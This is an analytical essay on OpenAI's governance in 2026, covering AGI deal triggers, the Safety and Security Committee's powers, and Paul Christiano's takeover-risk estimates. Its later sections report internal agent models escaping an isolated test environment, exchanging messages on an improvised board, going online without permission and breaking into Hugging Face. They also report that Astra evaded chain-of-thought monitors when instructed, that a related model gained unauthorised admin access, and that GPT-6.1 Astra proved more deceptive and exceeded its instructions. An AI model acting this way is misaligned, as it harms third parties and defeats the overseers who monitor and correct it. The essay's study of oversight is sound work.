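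Benchmarks measure capability more directly than economic growth does, but each covers only part of it. AI is now so good at programming that a test based on the coding agent OpenAI's executives discussed might well have led to a declaration of AGI. Nadella's test would have produced the opposite result, because the world economy is growing nowhere near 10% a year. His test also responds slowly, because businesses take time to adopt a new tool. A developer that stands to gain billions from passing a benchmark has a strong reason to train for it, and the score may then rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure.

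Financial triggers can miss the capability that matters for safety. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular but fairly harmless assistant, while a model able to break into other companies' systems might earn nothing because its developer never released it. Those who set safety thresholds must also choose between what is easy to measure and what is important, but with these thresholds the developer usually saves money by finding that its model has *not* reached them.

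Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI shows how little outsiders may learn about a deal's AGI trigger. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The companies blacked out the milestone in the version of the deal filed with regulators. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", according to GeekWire, but that does not rule out a deal in which AGI triggers a payment.

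By August Amazon had paid the full amount, although OpenAI had not gone public. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon did not identify any milestone that triggered the payment. There may not have been one, because the terms in Amazon's filing, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), let it buy the remaining shares at any time. The payment is therefore not evidence that anyone judged OpenAI to have reached AGI.

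### The promise to stop and assist

Another commitment in the Charter depends on a judgement about AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The commitment is meant to prevent a race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

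This is harder to judge than whether AGI already exists. OpenAI would have to forecast the progress of a competitor whose research is largely secret, and also decide whether that competitor was careful and had good values. The Charter does not name anyone to make these judgments. OpenAI's management knows the most about the field, but it would be deciding whether to give up its own business.

OpenAI's promise applies only if its directors believe both that AGI is close and that a rival is ahead, and current forecasts give them little reason to act on it. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AGI to be decades away, if it comes at all, so a board that accepted this view would conclude that no project was close to building it. Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026),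 a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. If the directors agreed with him, they might conclude that OpenAI would get there first, in which case the promise still would not apply.

The wording also works poorly when several companies are racing. Suppose two careful rivals each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years. Neither passes 50%, but if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64%. OpenAI could then keep competing in the situation the Charter describes as dangerous.

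OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to step aside for a rival. Its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the PBC to adopt the Charter, which was still on its website in September 2026. But new principles that OpenAI issued in April left out the promise, according to a news report copied by index.vn. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts the commitment and to explain how it would carry it out. OpenAI could usefully answer by naming an outside body to compare its progress with a rival's, though both companies would have to let that body see their unreleased models.

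## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can still stop OpenAI from releasing a model, although by April 2026 the board had apparently lost its power to keep AGI from Microsoft. The SSC oversees safety and security across OpenAI, including its for-profit company. It began in 2024 as an advisory group that included Altman. None of its members are now OpenAI employees, and agreements with two state attorneys general protect its powers. One member has said publicly that people could lose control of AI within a year.

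### From advisory group to independent committee

OpenAI's board set up the SSC on May 28, 2024, six months after Altman's return, as the company began training its next frontier model. OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead it: Taylor as chair, Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five employees also joined, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

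The employees knew the models well, but they would have been judging their own work alongside their chief executive. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become independent, and the board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a new committee of four outside directors: D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Zico Kolter. Kolter, who became chair, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. It would also approve OpenAI's framework for deciding whether a model was fit to launch.

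The new committee was more independent, but it relied more on briefings because Kolter was its only remaining AI researcher. Company leaders briefed members on safety evaluations before major releases, and members also had regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. The committee reviewed OpenAI's criteria and test results for o1, a model the company released that September. OpenAI did not mention any tests that the committee had run itself.

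### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating its business from the nonprofit, which would then have focused on philanthropy and had no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. The next day Delaware announced that it would not object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, which are largely the same as California's.

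| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What OpenAI had not disclosed by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | How OpenAI decides which issues these are |
| Approval | The SSC has an approval right over the PBC's actions on safety and security | The contract that creates this right |
| Releases | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own thresholds | Which releases it has delayed, and why |
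| The SSC's chair | Sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, and may attend all PBC board meetings | How the chair uses this access |
| Resources | The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | What the PBC has provided |

The mission-only duty differs greatly from the usual law for a PBC, whose directors must weigh stockholders' interests along with the public's. In the earlier example, a failed release would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a delay would cause a loss of 20. Suppose 15 of those 20 units are lost profit and the other 5 are harm to people who have to wait for a useful product. A board that counts both should delay if the chance of failure is above 2%. OpenAI's directors may count only the 5 units, so they should delay if it is above 0.5%. The geometric mean of the two advisers' estimates was 1.04%, so a board relying on that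 figure should release under the ordinary duty but delay under OpenAI's.

In practice, directors could still take profit into account. They could argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Both are arguments about the mission, and either might be correct. A director who wanted to release a model for commercial reasons could also sincerely make either argument.

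The approval right is hard to assess because the memorandum defines it as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI has not published a full account of that practice. The details are in a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024, and in a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. The public is not entitled to a copy of the contract, although California's attorney general is.

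The power to halt releases is clearer. The SSC can act without first showing that a model has crossed a threshold, so it can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the thresholds were written. However, the memorandum describes a power to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". On a narrow reading, the committee could stop a release but could not stop the company from training a model or using it internally. On a broader reading, it could stop those too, because it also oversees "model development" and has its approval right. The contract might settle which reading is correct.

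The chair has no duty to the PBC's stockholders because he is not one of its directors. He is entitled to everything that PBC directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety. This would prevent executives from telling the PBC's board about a danger without telling him. It would not help if executives told neither the board nor the chair, as Toner says happened when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

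Under the agreement on resources, the Foundation's board decides what the Foundation reasonably needs if the Foundation and the PBC disagree. So if the SSC lacks staff, the Foundation's directors have the legal means to get them.

### Enforcement of the agreements

If OpenAI breaks its promises, the attorneys general can take it to court. They must also receive advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions such as a change of control, not release decisions. The state relied on information that OpenAI supplied about the restructuring, and its ability to detect a broken promise will depend heavily on what OpenAI tells it.

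The memorandum named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not protect his place or those of the committee's other members. The Foundation's board could replace him with another director who does not sit on the PBC's board. The Foundation could also give up the special class of shares that lets it appoint the PBC's directors, though it would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked for confirmation that the nonprofit's powers will survive the listing.

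Early reactions focused on whether anyone would use these powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or required changes to a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, was "cautiously optimistic" but thought the commitments might never be put into practice.

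### The committee's record

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or data before a final review had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is good evidence against at least the strongest form of Weissman's claim, because he said under oath that the committee had affected the timing of releases. But he did not publicly identify the models, the dangers, the length of the delays or what the company changed as a result. It is also unclear whether the delays came before or after the 2025 agreements. Without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed, it is hard to say whether two delays is a lot. Two out of five would suggest a demanding committee, while two out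 of fifty could mean either that the committee was lenient or that the company rarely brought it an unsafe model.

The lack of pushback also has more than one explanation. OpenAI's management may accept the committee's authority, which would be a considerable improvement on 2023, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that did the company little harm. A delay that management strongly opposed, such as one that let a competitor release first, would be a better test of the committee's authority.

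The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A company that expects detailed questions has a reason to collect better evidence before it asks for approval. A part-time committee can also request data more easily than it can halt a release, because members need only say that they don't yet know enough. These requests work less well if management chooses which data to send, and a committee without technical staff may struggle to notice what is missing.

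OpenAI has asked the SSC to oversee its investigation of the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into another company, Hugging Face. As of September, the public did not know whether management had told the committee about earlier failures in the same test environments. If management had, it is unclear why the tests continued. If it had not, the committee's power to stop releases was of little use against a danger that arose before any release.

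The public should eventually learn more from the yearly report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission that the PBC promised in the 2025 agreements. The first report was due about a year after the restructuring in late October 2025, and OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026. The memorandum does not explicitly require the report to cover the SSC's decisions, and OpenAI could probably meet the requirement by describing its products and charitable grants.

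### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain's September report is the most detailed public criticism of the committee. It was written by staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, both of which want stronger oversight of OpenAI. The report acknowledges that Kolter's testimony is encouraging, but argues that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to oversee the company properly.

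They found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). As far as anyone outside knows, the committee depends on these people for its technical work, and they work for the company it oversees.

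Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the fullest statement of OpenAI's view at the trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

There is a sensible case for this division because safety researchers need access to models and computing power, and can fix problems more easily when they work beside the engineers. Duplicating the 200-person staff at the Foundation would be wasteful. The lawyer also asked about research, so Taylor's answer should not be taken as a full description of the nonprofit's role. But oversight needs far fewer people than research. A handful of experts could read the raw results, choose some tests of their own and tell the directors which of management's conclusions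 are weak. This work is close to an internal auditor's, and the 200 staff at the PBC can't do it independently.

The Foundation can afford oversight staff. Its stake in the PBC is worth nearly $200 billion, and in March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. One percent of that $1 billion would pay for ten specialists at $1 million each. The Foundation can also demand reasonable resources from the PBC, so a lack of oversight staff would be largely its directors' choice.

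The critics' second complaint concerns who those directors are. The report lists ten, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. A director who serves on both boards has to approve the PBC's plans in one role and supervise them in the other. The 2025 agreements require such directors to take yearly training from the PBC's compliance chief and outside lawyers on their duties to each board.

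Six of the ten also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman holds investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are also OpenAI customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. The PBC's board itself decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

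This criticism applies more to the boards than to the SSC. Of the four directors OpenAI named to the independent committee in September 2024, only D'Angelo is among the six. Customers also have mixed interests, because a bank that uses OpenAI's models wants new versions quickly but would suffer if they were unsafe. The overlap between the boards seems the more serious problem, since the same people who set the PBC's strategy decide who serves on the committee and how much help it gets.

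### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He has also evaluated frontier models for the US government, most recently at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

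The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He can therefore hear executives explain their plans but can't vote on the PBC's budget or strategy. He does vote on the Foundation's board, which appoints and removes the PBC's directors.

Christiano remained a senior adviser at CAISI when he joined. As an adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so CAISI loses his help in evaluating any company's models. The recusal protects the government from a conflict of interest and does not limit what he can do on the SSC.

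His appointment may also fulfill a promise in the 2025 agreements that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the SSC's chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's summary requires two such directors including the chair, and Christiano and Kolter qualify. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to the chair. If "current" means someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the existing directors had to leave the PBC's board. If it means anyone on the nonprofit's board at the deadline, he does qualify. The second reading gives the public nearly the same protection, though the first would also have reduced the overlap between the boards.

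### What Christiano thinks the risk is

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains why he thinks the danger is close. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's AI research within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better AI could produce better AI researchers, which could improve AI again. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome limits on computing power and the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

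Christiano's other concern is how developers train AI agents. Training rewards an agent for success as the developer measures it, and an agent that learns to pursue the reward may have reason to deceive people or resist their control. He writes that recent incidents suggest this risk is more than theoretical. A rapid increase in capability would make alignment harder and leave less time to work on it. If developers built superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, he expects that people would permanently lose control of it.

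He put numbers on this in September and made several further estimates in November:

| When and where | Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 9, statement | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 9, statement | The same within three years | 15% |
| November, Hinton Lectures | Misalignment stops people living normally within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | "Maybe 20 percent" |
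| November, Hinton Lectures | AI takeover if developers build as fast as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 16, interview | AI takeover within one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 16, interview | Superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down | About one in three |

The September figures show that he already expected the danger to grow. If nothing happened in the first year, the combined risk over the next two would be about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year. He said the numbers were meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is and did not come from a precise model.

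*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives the usual reading of the November interview. That reading suggests that the board member's estimate had more than doubled from 4% in September. In the interview itself (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said more loosely that the risk was "more like" 10% than 1%. People who think in orders of magnitude might say that of anything above about 3%, since the geometric midpoint is 3.2%, so even his September estimate would qualify. He also said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

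Still, he seems to have become more worried. In Toronto on November 10, he called the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming", according to Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). The 20% figure, from Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (2026), covers a wider range of outcomes than takeover, so it does not contradict the 10%.

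Christiano's alarm is stronger evidence than a warning from someone who has always expected disaster, because he used to be an optimist by the standards of his field. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But other experts disagree with him by a wide margin. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity at 1% by 2030, even if progress is rapid. Loss of control need not kill that many people, which accounts for some of the gap but probably not all of it.

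### What one expert can change

Christiano can ask questions that most directors wouldn't know to ask. He can tell whether an evaluation gave a model enough time and good enough tools, and whether a safeguard fixed the cause of a failure or only its symptoms. Kolter could already do some of this, but he was the only member with comparable technical training. With two experts, the other members can see whether they agree. If both find the evidence for a release weak, a lawyer or a retired general has a good reason to vote against it. If they disagree, the others can have them question each other, as Cambridge residents did with biologists.

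Unlike Cambridge's city manager, who kept partisans off the residents' panel, OpenAI has appointed someone with a strong and public opinion to the body that decides. He has a vote and access to confidential evidence, and the dissenting biologists had neither. But his colleagues may discount what he says about a particular model because they already know what he thinks about AI in general.

Some critics worry more about OpenAI's effect on Christiano. In a reply to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The critic took Christiano's decision to join as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. Christiano's remarks in November are fairly strong evidence against that prediction. Speaking as a private citizen,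 he told Patel that the industry's risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for it to notice when things began to go wrong. But a director can more easily warn about the industry than disclose details of his own company's mistakes, which he may have to keep confidential.

Wilkins instead asks why someone with these beliefs stays on the board. Christiano's stated reason is that, although he does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He said outsiders should judge every developer by behavior and results they can verify, but so far they can verify little about his own committee.

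His main proposal would test the limits of the SSC's power. He thinks AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down even if it saw the system going wrong. A ban on releases would not stop this research, because it takes place inside the company. The committee would have to rely on the broader reading of its powers, and the PBC could object that pausing research is a matter of business strategy.

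An expert on the committee also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts as they used to. The three have an obvious grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing them. But fear among the staff would harm the committee even if the dismissals were fair, because employees who are unsure of the rules may say nothing.

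### When the members disagree

The committee had four members in November 2025. If nobody has left since, Christiano is the fifth. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, but under Delaware's default rule a majority of the members present at a meeting decides. Christiano would then need the votes of two other members to stop a release if all five attended.

A vote can give a different answer from the members' combined estimate of the risk. Suppose they should delay a release if the chance of severe failure is above 0.5%, as in the earlier example. One member puts it at 5%, two at 0.3%, one at 0.2% and one at 0.1%. Release wins the vote four to one, but the average estimate is 1.18%, which favors delay. The vote doesn't reflect how high the dissenting member's estimate is. The average gives that member much more influence, perhaps too much if the others have read the same evidence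 and have good reasons for their confidence.

Christiano's estimate of takeover risk does not determine his vote on a given release either, because it covers all developers and one model may add little to the total. If he thought the industry's risk over the next year was 10% with a certain release and 9.8% without it, the release would add 0.2 percentage points, and he could vote for it under the same 0.5% rule. He might still want to delay it because many small additions make up the 10%. The committee would then have to decide whether to judge each model alone or as part of a race, which more test results would not settle.

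The form of the committee's power also matters when a vote is tied, which was possible with the four members it had before Christiano joined. A tie would stop a release that needed the committee's approval, but would let it go ahead if the committee could only order a halt. The memorandum gives the committee both powers and does not specify how they interact. With five members, a tie is less likely but could still happen if one is absent.

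Besides holding a final vote, members who disagree can ask for more data, which Kolter says has delayed models before, or approve a limited release with extra monitoring. Both are good compromises when members disagree about what a model can do, but they are less useful when members agree on the evidence and differ over how much risk is acceptable.

A member who loses the vote could take the matter to the full Foundation board, where most directors also serve on the PBC's board. The memorandum provides for meetings with California's attorney general twice a year, but it assigns them to the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee and does not mention the SSC.

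## OpenAI, 2026: a breach by its own models and two release decisions

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control. Over the next ten weeks, it slowed its training, released a model whose hacking ability reached the highest level in its safety framework, and withheld a later version of that model. The SSC had authority over at least the release decisions, but there is little public information about what it did.

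### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running the models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, and intended them to work separately and offline. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026. The account of the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an article about the company's longer technical report, and the date testing resumed comes from Not For Private Gain.

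| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | On-call staff | Traced a security alert to the message board and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Leaders of the response to an outage that the agents had caused | Did not know about the message board or why the agents' messages mattered |
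| July 7 | OpenAI | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI's investigators | Traced the break-in to the company's own models, after an alert the day before |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Told the public |

The agents had broken into Hugging Face on July 11, four days after testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's directors could therefore have read news reports of it before anyone at the company could have told them that OpenAI was involved.

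### What the committee heard

The first public sign of the SSC's involvement is OpenAI's July 21 announcement (2026), which said the company was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their impact. The committee had presumably heard of the breach within a day or so of the company discovering it. On July 23 Brockman dodged journalists' questions and said the investigation was continuing. The next day a spokesperson said OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from" the SSC, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28 OpenAI added that it would take the finished review to the SSC and to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders.

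None of these statements gives the date of the first briefing or makes clear whether the committee had heard about the May sighting, the June alert or the July outage at the time. "Oversight" of the review could mean that the directors chose the questions and interviewed staff, or only that they read drafts. Either way, their position was awkward, because a thorough review would have to cover whether they should have known more.

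METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate report on August 26. It covered the models' behavior but not what the directors had heard, which state officials may learn more about. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

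### A failure below the boardroom

In 2023 OpenAI's directors complained that executives did not pass on what they knew. The problem in the summer of 2026 seems to have been different. One team had seen the messages, and on-call staff had seen them again a month later, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that either sighting was important. However honest management was, it could not have given the SSC an accurate account of the danger on July 5, because it did not have one.

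If OpenAI had already followed Boeing's later rule of telling directors about serious incidents within about 24 hours, the committee would have learned that an internal service had crashed and that the security team had found a weakness and was repairing it. Most directors would have found that reassuring. Such a report would have resembled the ones to Boeing's board that the judge called yellow flags.

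The early signs were also hard to interpret. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work together, so one agent leaving a note for another could look like a minor fault. The forbidden internet access was harder to excuse, because people could recognize that an offline system had gone online without understanding the agents' behavior. Not For Private Gain argues that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI accepts that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response. The critics are probably right that staff could have prevented the breach, but that does not mean directors could have prevented it with the reports they would have received.

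A pre-release review by the committee would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The directors could still have asked which of the company's activities had no monitoring, and executives could have answered in May without understanding anything about the message board. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, which the company also ran with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after it knew what to look for, but it suggests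 that the gap was worth finding.

### The August slowdown

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This type of training rewards a model for success at tasks. The company announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Engineers used the time to better isolate test environments and to extend monitoring to all training and evaluation in which the more capable models use tools.

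OpenAI put the computing cost of monitoring at roughly 20% of the cost of running the models being monitored. The company also reported large delays to its research, which are evidence that management took the breach seriously, at least once it understood what had happened.

A new model, Astra, was a separate reason for caution. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

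OpenAI told the public about Astra within days of the tests. It disclosed the message board at Black Hat, a security conference in August, more than two months after a team first saw an agent using it. One likely reason for the difference is that the safety framework already described what a dangerous result in a hacking test would look like and how staff should respond. The team in May seems to have had no comparable guidance that the company's leaders needed to hear about agents exchanging messages.

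On August 28 OpenAI restarted its largest run. This decision may have mattered more than most releases, because the breach had shown that a model can do harm while it is still in training or testing. The SSC might not control such decisions if its power to halt covers only releases. Neither the August 18 announcement nor the restart announcement mentions the committee.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

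OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, has two upper levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

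The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. It also declared that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI had not finished the standard that the safeguards were supposed to meet. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework dates from April 2025 and sets out no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached that level. The company promised a revision on August 18 but designated and released Astra without making it. The campaign concludes that OpenAI was improvising its protections when it needed them.

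OpenAI can reasonably answer part of this. Nobody in April 2025 could have listed the right protections for a model that did not exist, and the framework did contain the general rule that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk. The company had also delayed Astra for several weeks and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that this would block some legitimate defensive work. Still, the reason to write a standard early is to settle it before the company has a finished product to sell. By September, with the launch a few days away, anyone who reviewed the release had to decide both what counted as enough protection and whether Astra had it.

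In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The company can face penalties for breaking it, but the framework largely applies to models deployed outside the company, so it would have had limited bearing on an internal prototype.

### Conflicting evidence on Astra

The evidence on how Astra behaves was mixed. Most of it comes from *Path to Astra* and from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) summarises the last finding in the table, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

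| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation based on the Hugging Face breach | The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits systems in 56% of tests, Astra in none |
| OpenAI's attempts to trick models into harmful hacking | Astra refused 91.5% of requests, Sol 59% |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol |
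| OpenAI's tests of its own monitors | Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and sometimes evaded the monitors when told to |
| UK government simulations, published on September 28 | Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models |

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. A director would have had to ask how far the finding on monitors weakened that claim, since a model that can hide its reasoning may also be able to behave well only during tests. Suppose a director starts with a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a well-aligned model always passes the tests. A pass lowers that chance to about 2% if the tests catch 80% of misaligned models, but only to about 7% if they catch 30%.

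OpenAI replies that Astra evaded its monitors mainly when researchers instructed it to, and that it broke security rules less often than Sol overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but the British results show that a model's behavior depends heavily on the test. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which might make its attacks less alarming. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found them concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real. The British results appeared almost four weeks after the release, too late to inform a decision in early September.

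OpenAI's public summary was also narrower than it might sound. The company wrote that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Axios reports that another internal model from the same family had gained unauthorised administrator access within OpenAI's systems on July 19. Both statements can be true, but a director who heard only the first would have known less about the family's record than the technical report disclosed.

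### Did the committee approve the release?

OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3 describe Astra's dangers and safeguards in some detail, but none mentions the SSC. They therefore do not show whether the committee approved the release, reviewed it without a vote or set any conditions.

The committee probably did look at Astra. Kolter had testified in May about its "final review" of models, and skipping the first model at the Critical level would be strange. But the framework requires only that the committee oversee leadership's decisions, which it could do after they were made. A committee can also review a release without having much influence on it. OpenAI's leaders learned on August 6 that Astra might be Critical, so the committee had at most four weeks to consider what that meant. Christiano joined six days after the release, too late to help.

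The staff who prepare such evidence may have been changing too. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company's head of safety systems had also announced his departure days before the breach. A part-time committee depends on people who know a test's history and can explain why an earlier version failed, so such turnover matters even if the formal process stays the same.

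AI models are also becoming part of the process that directors oversee. OpenAI said Astra was the first model whose training other models played a significant role in supervising, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An employee who reports on that training may be passing on a judgement first made by a model, so directors have good reason to ask how often people checked it.

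### GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, explained that the model had done poorly on alignment tests. Jackson reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

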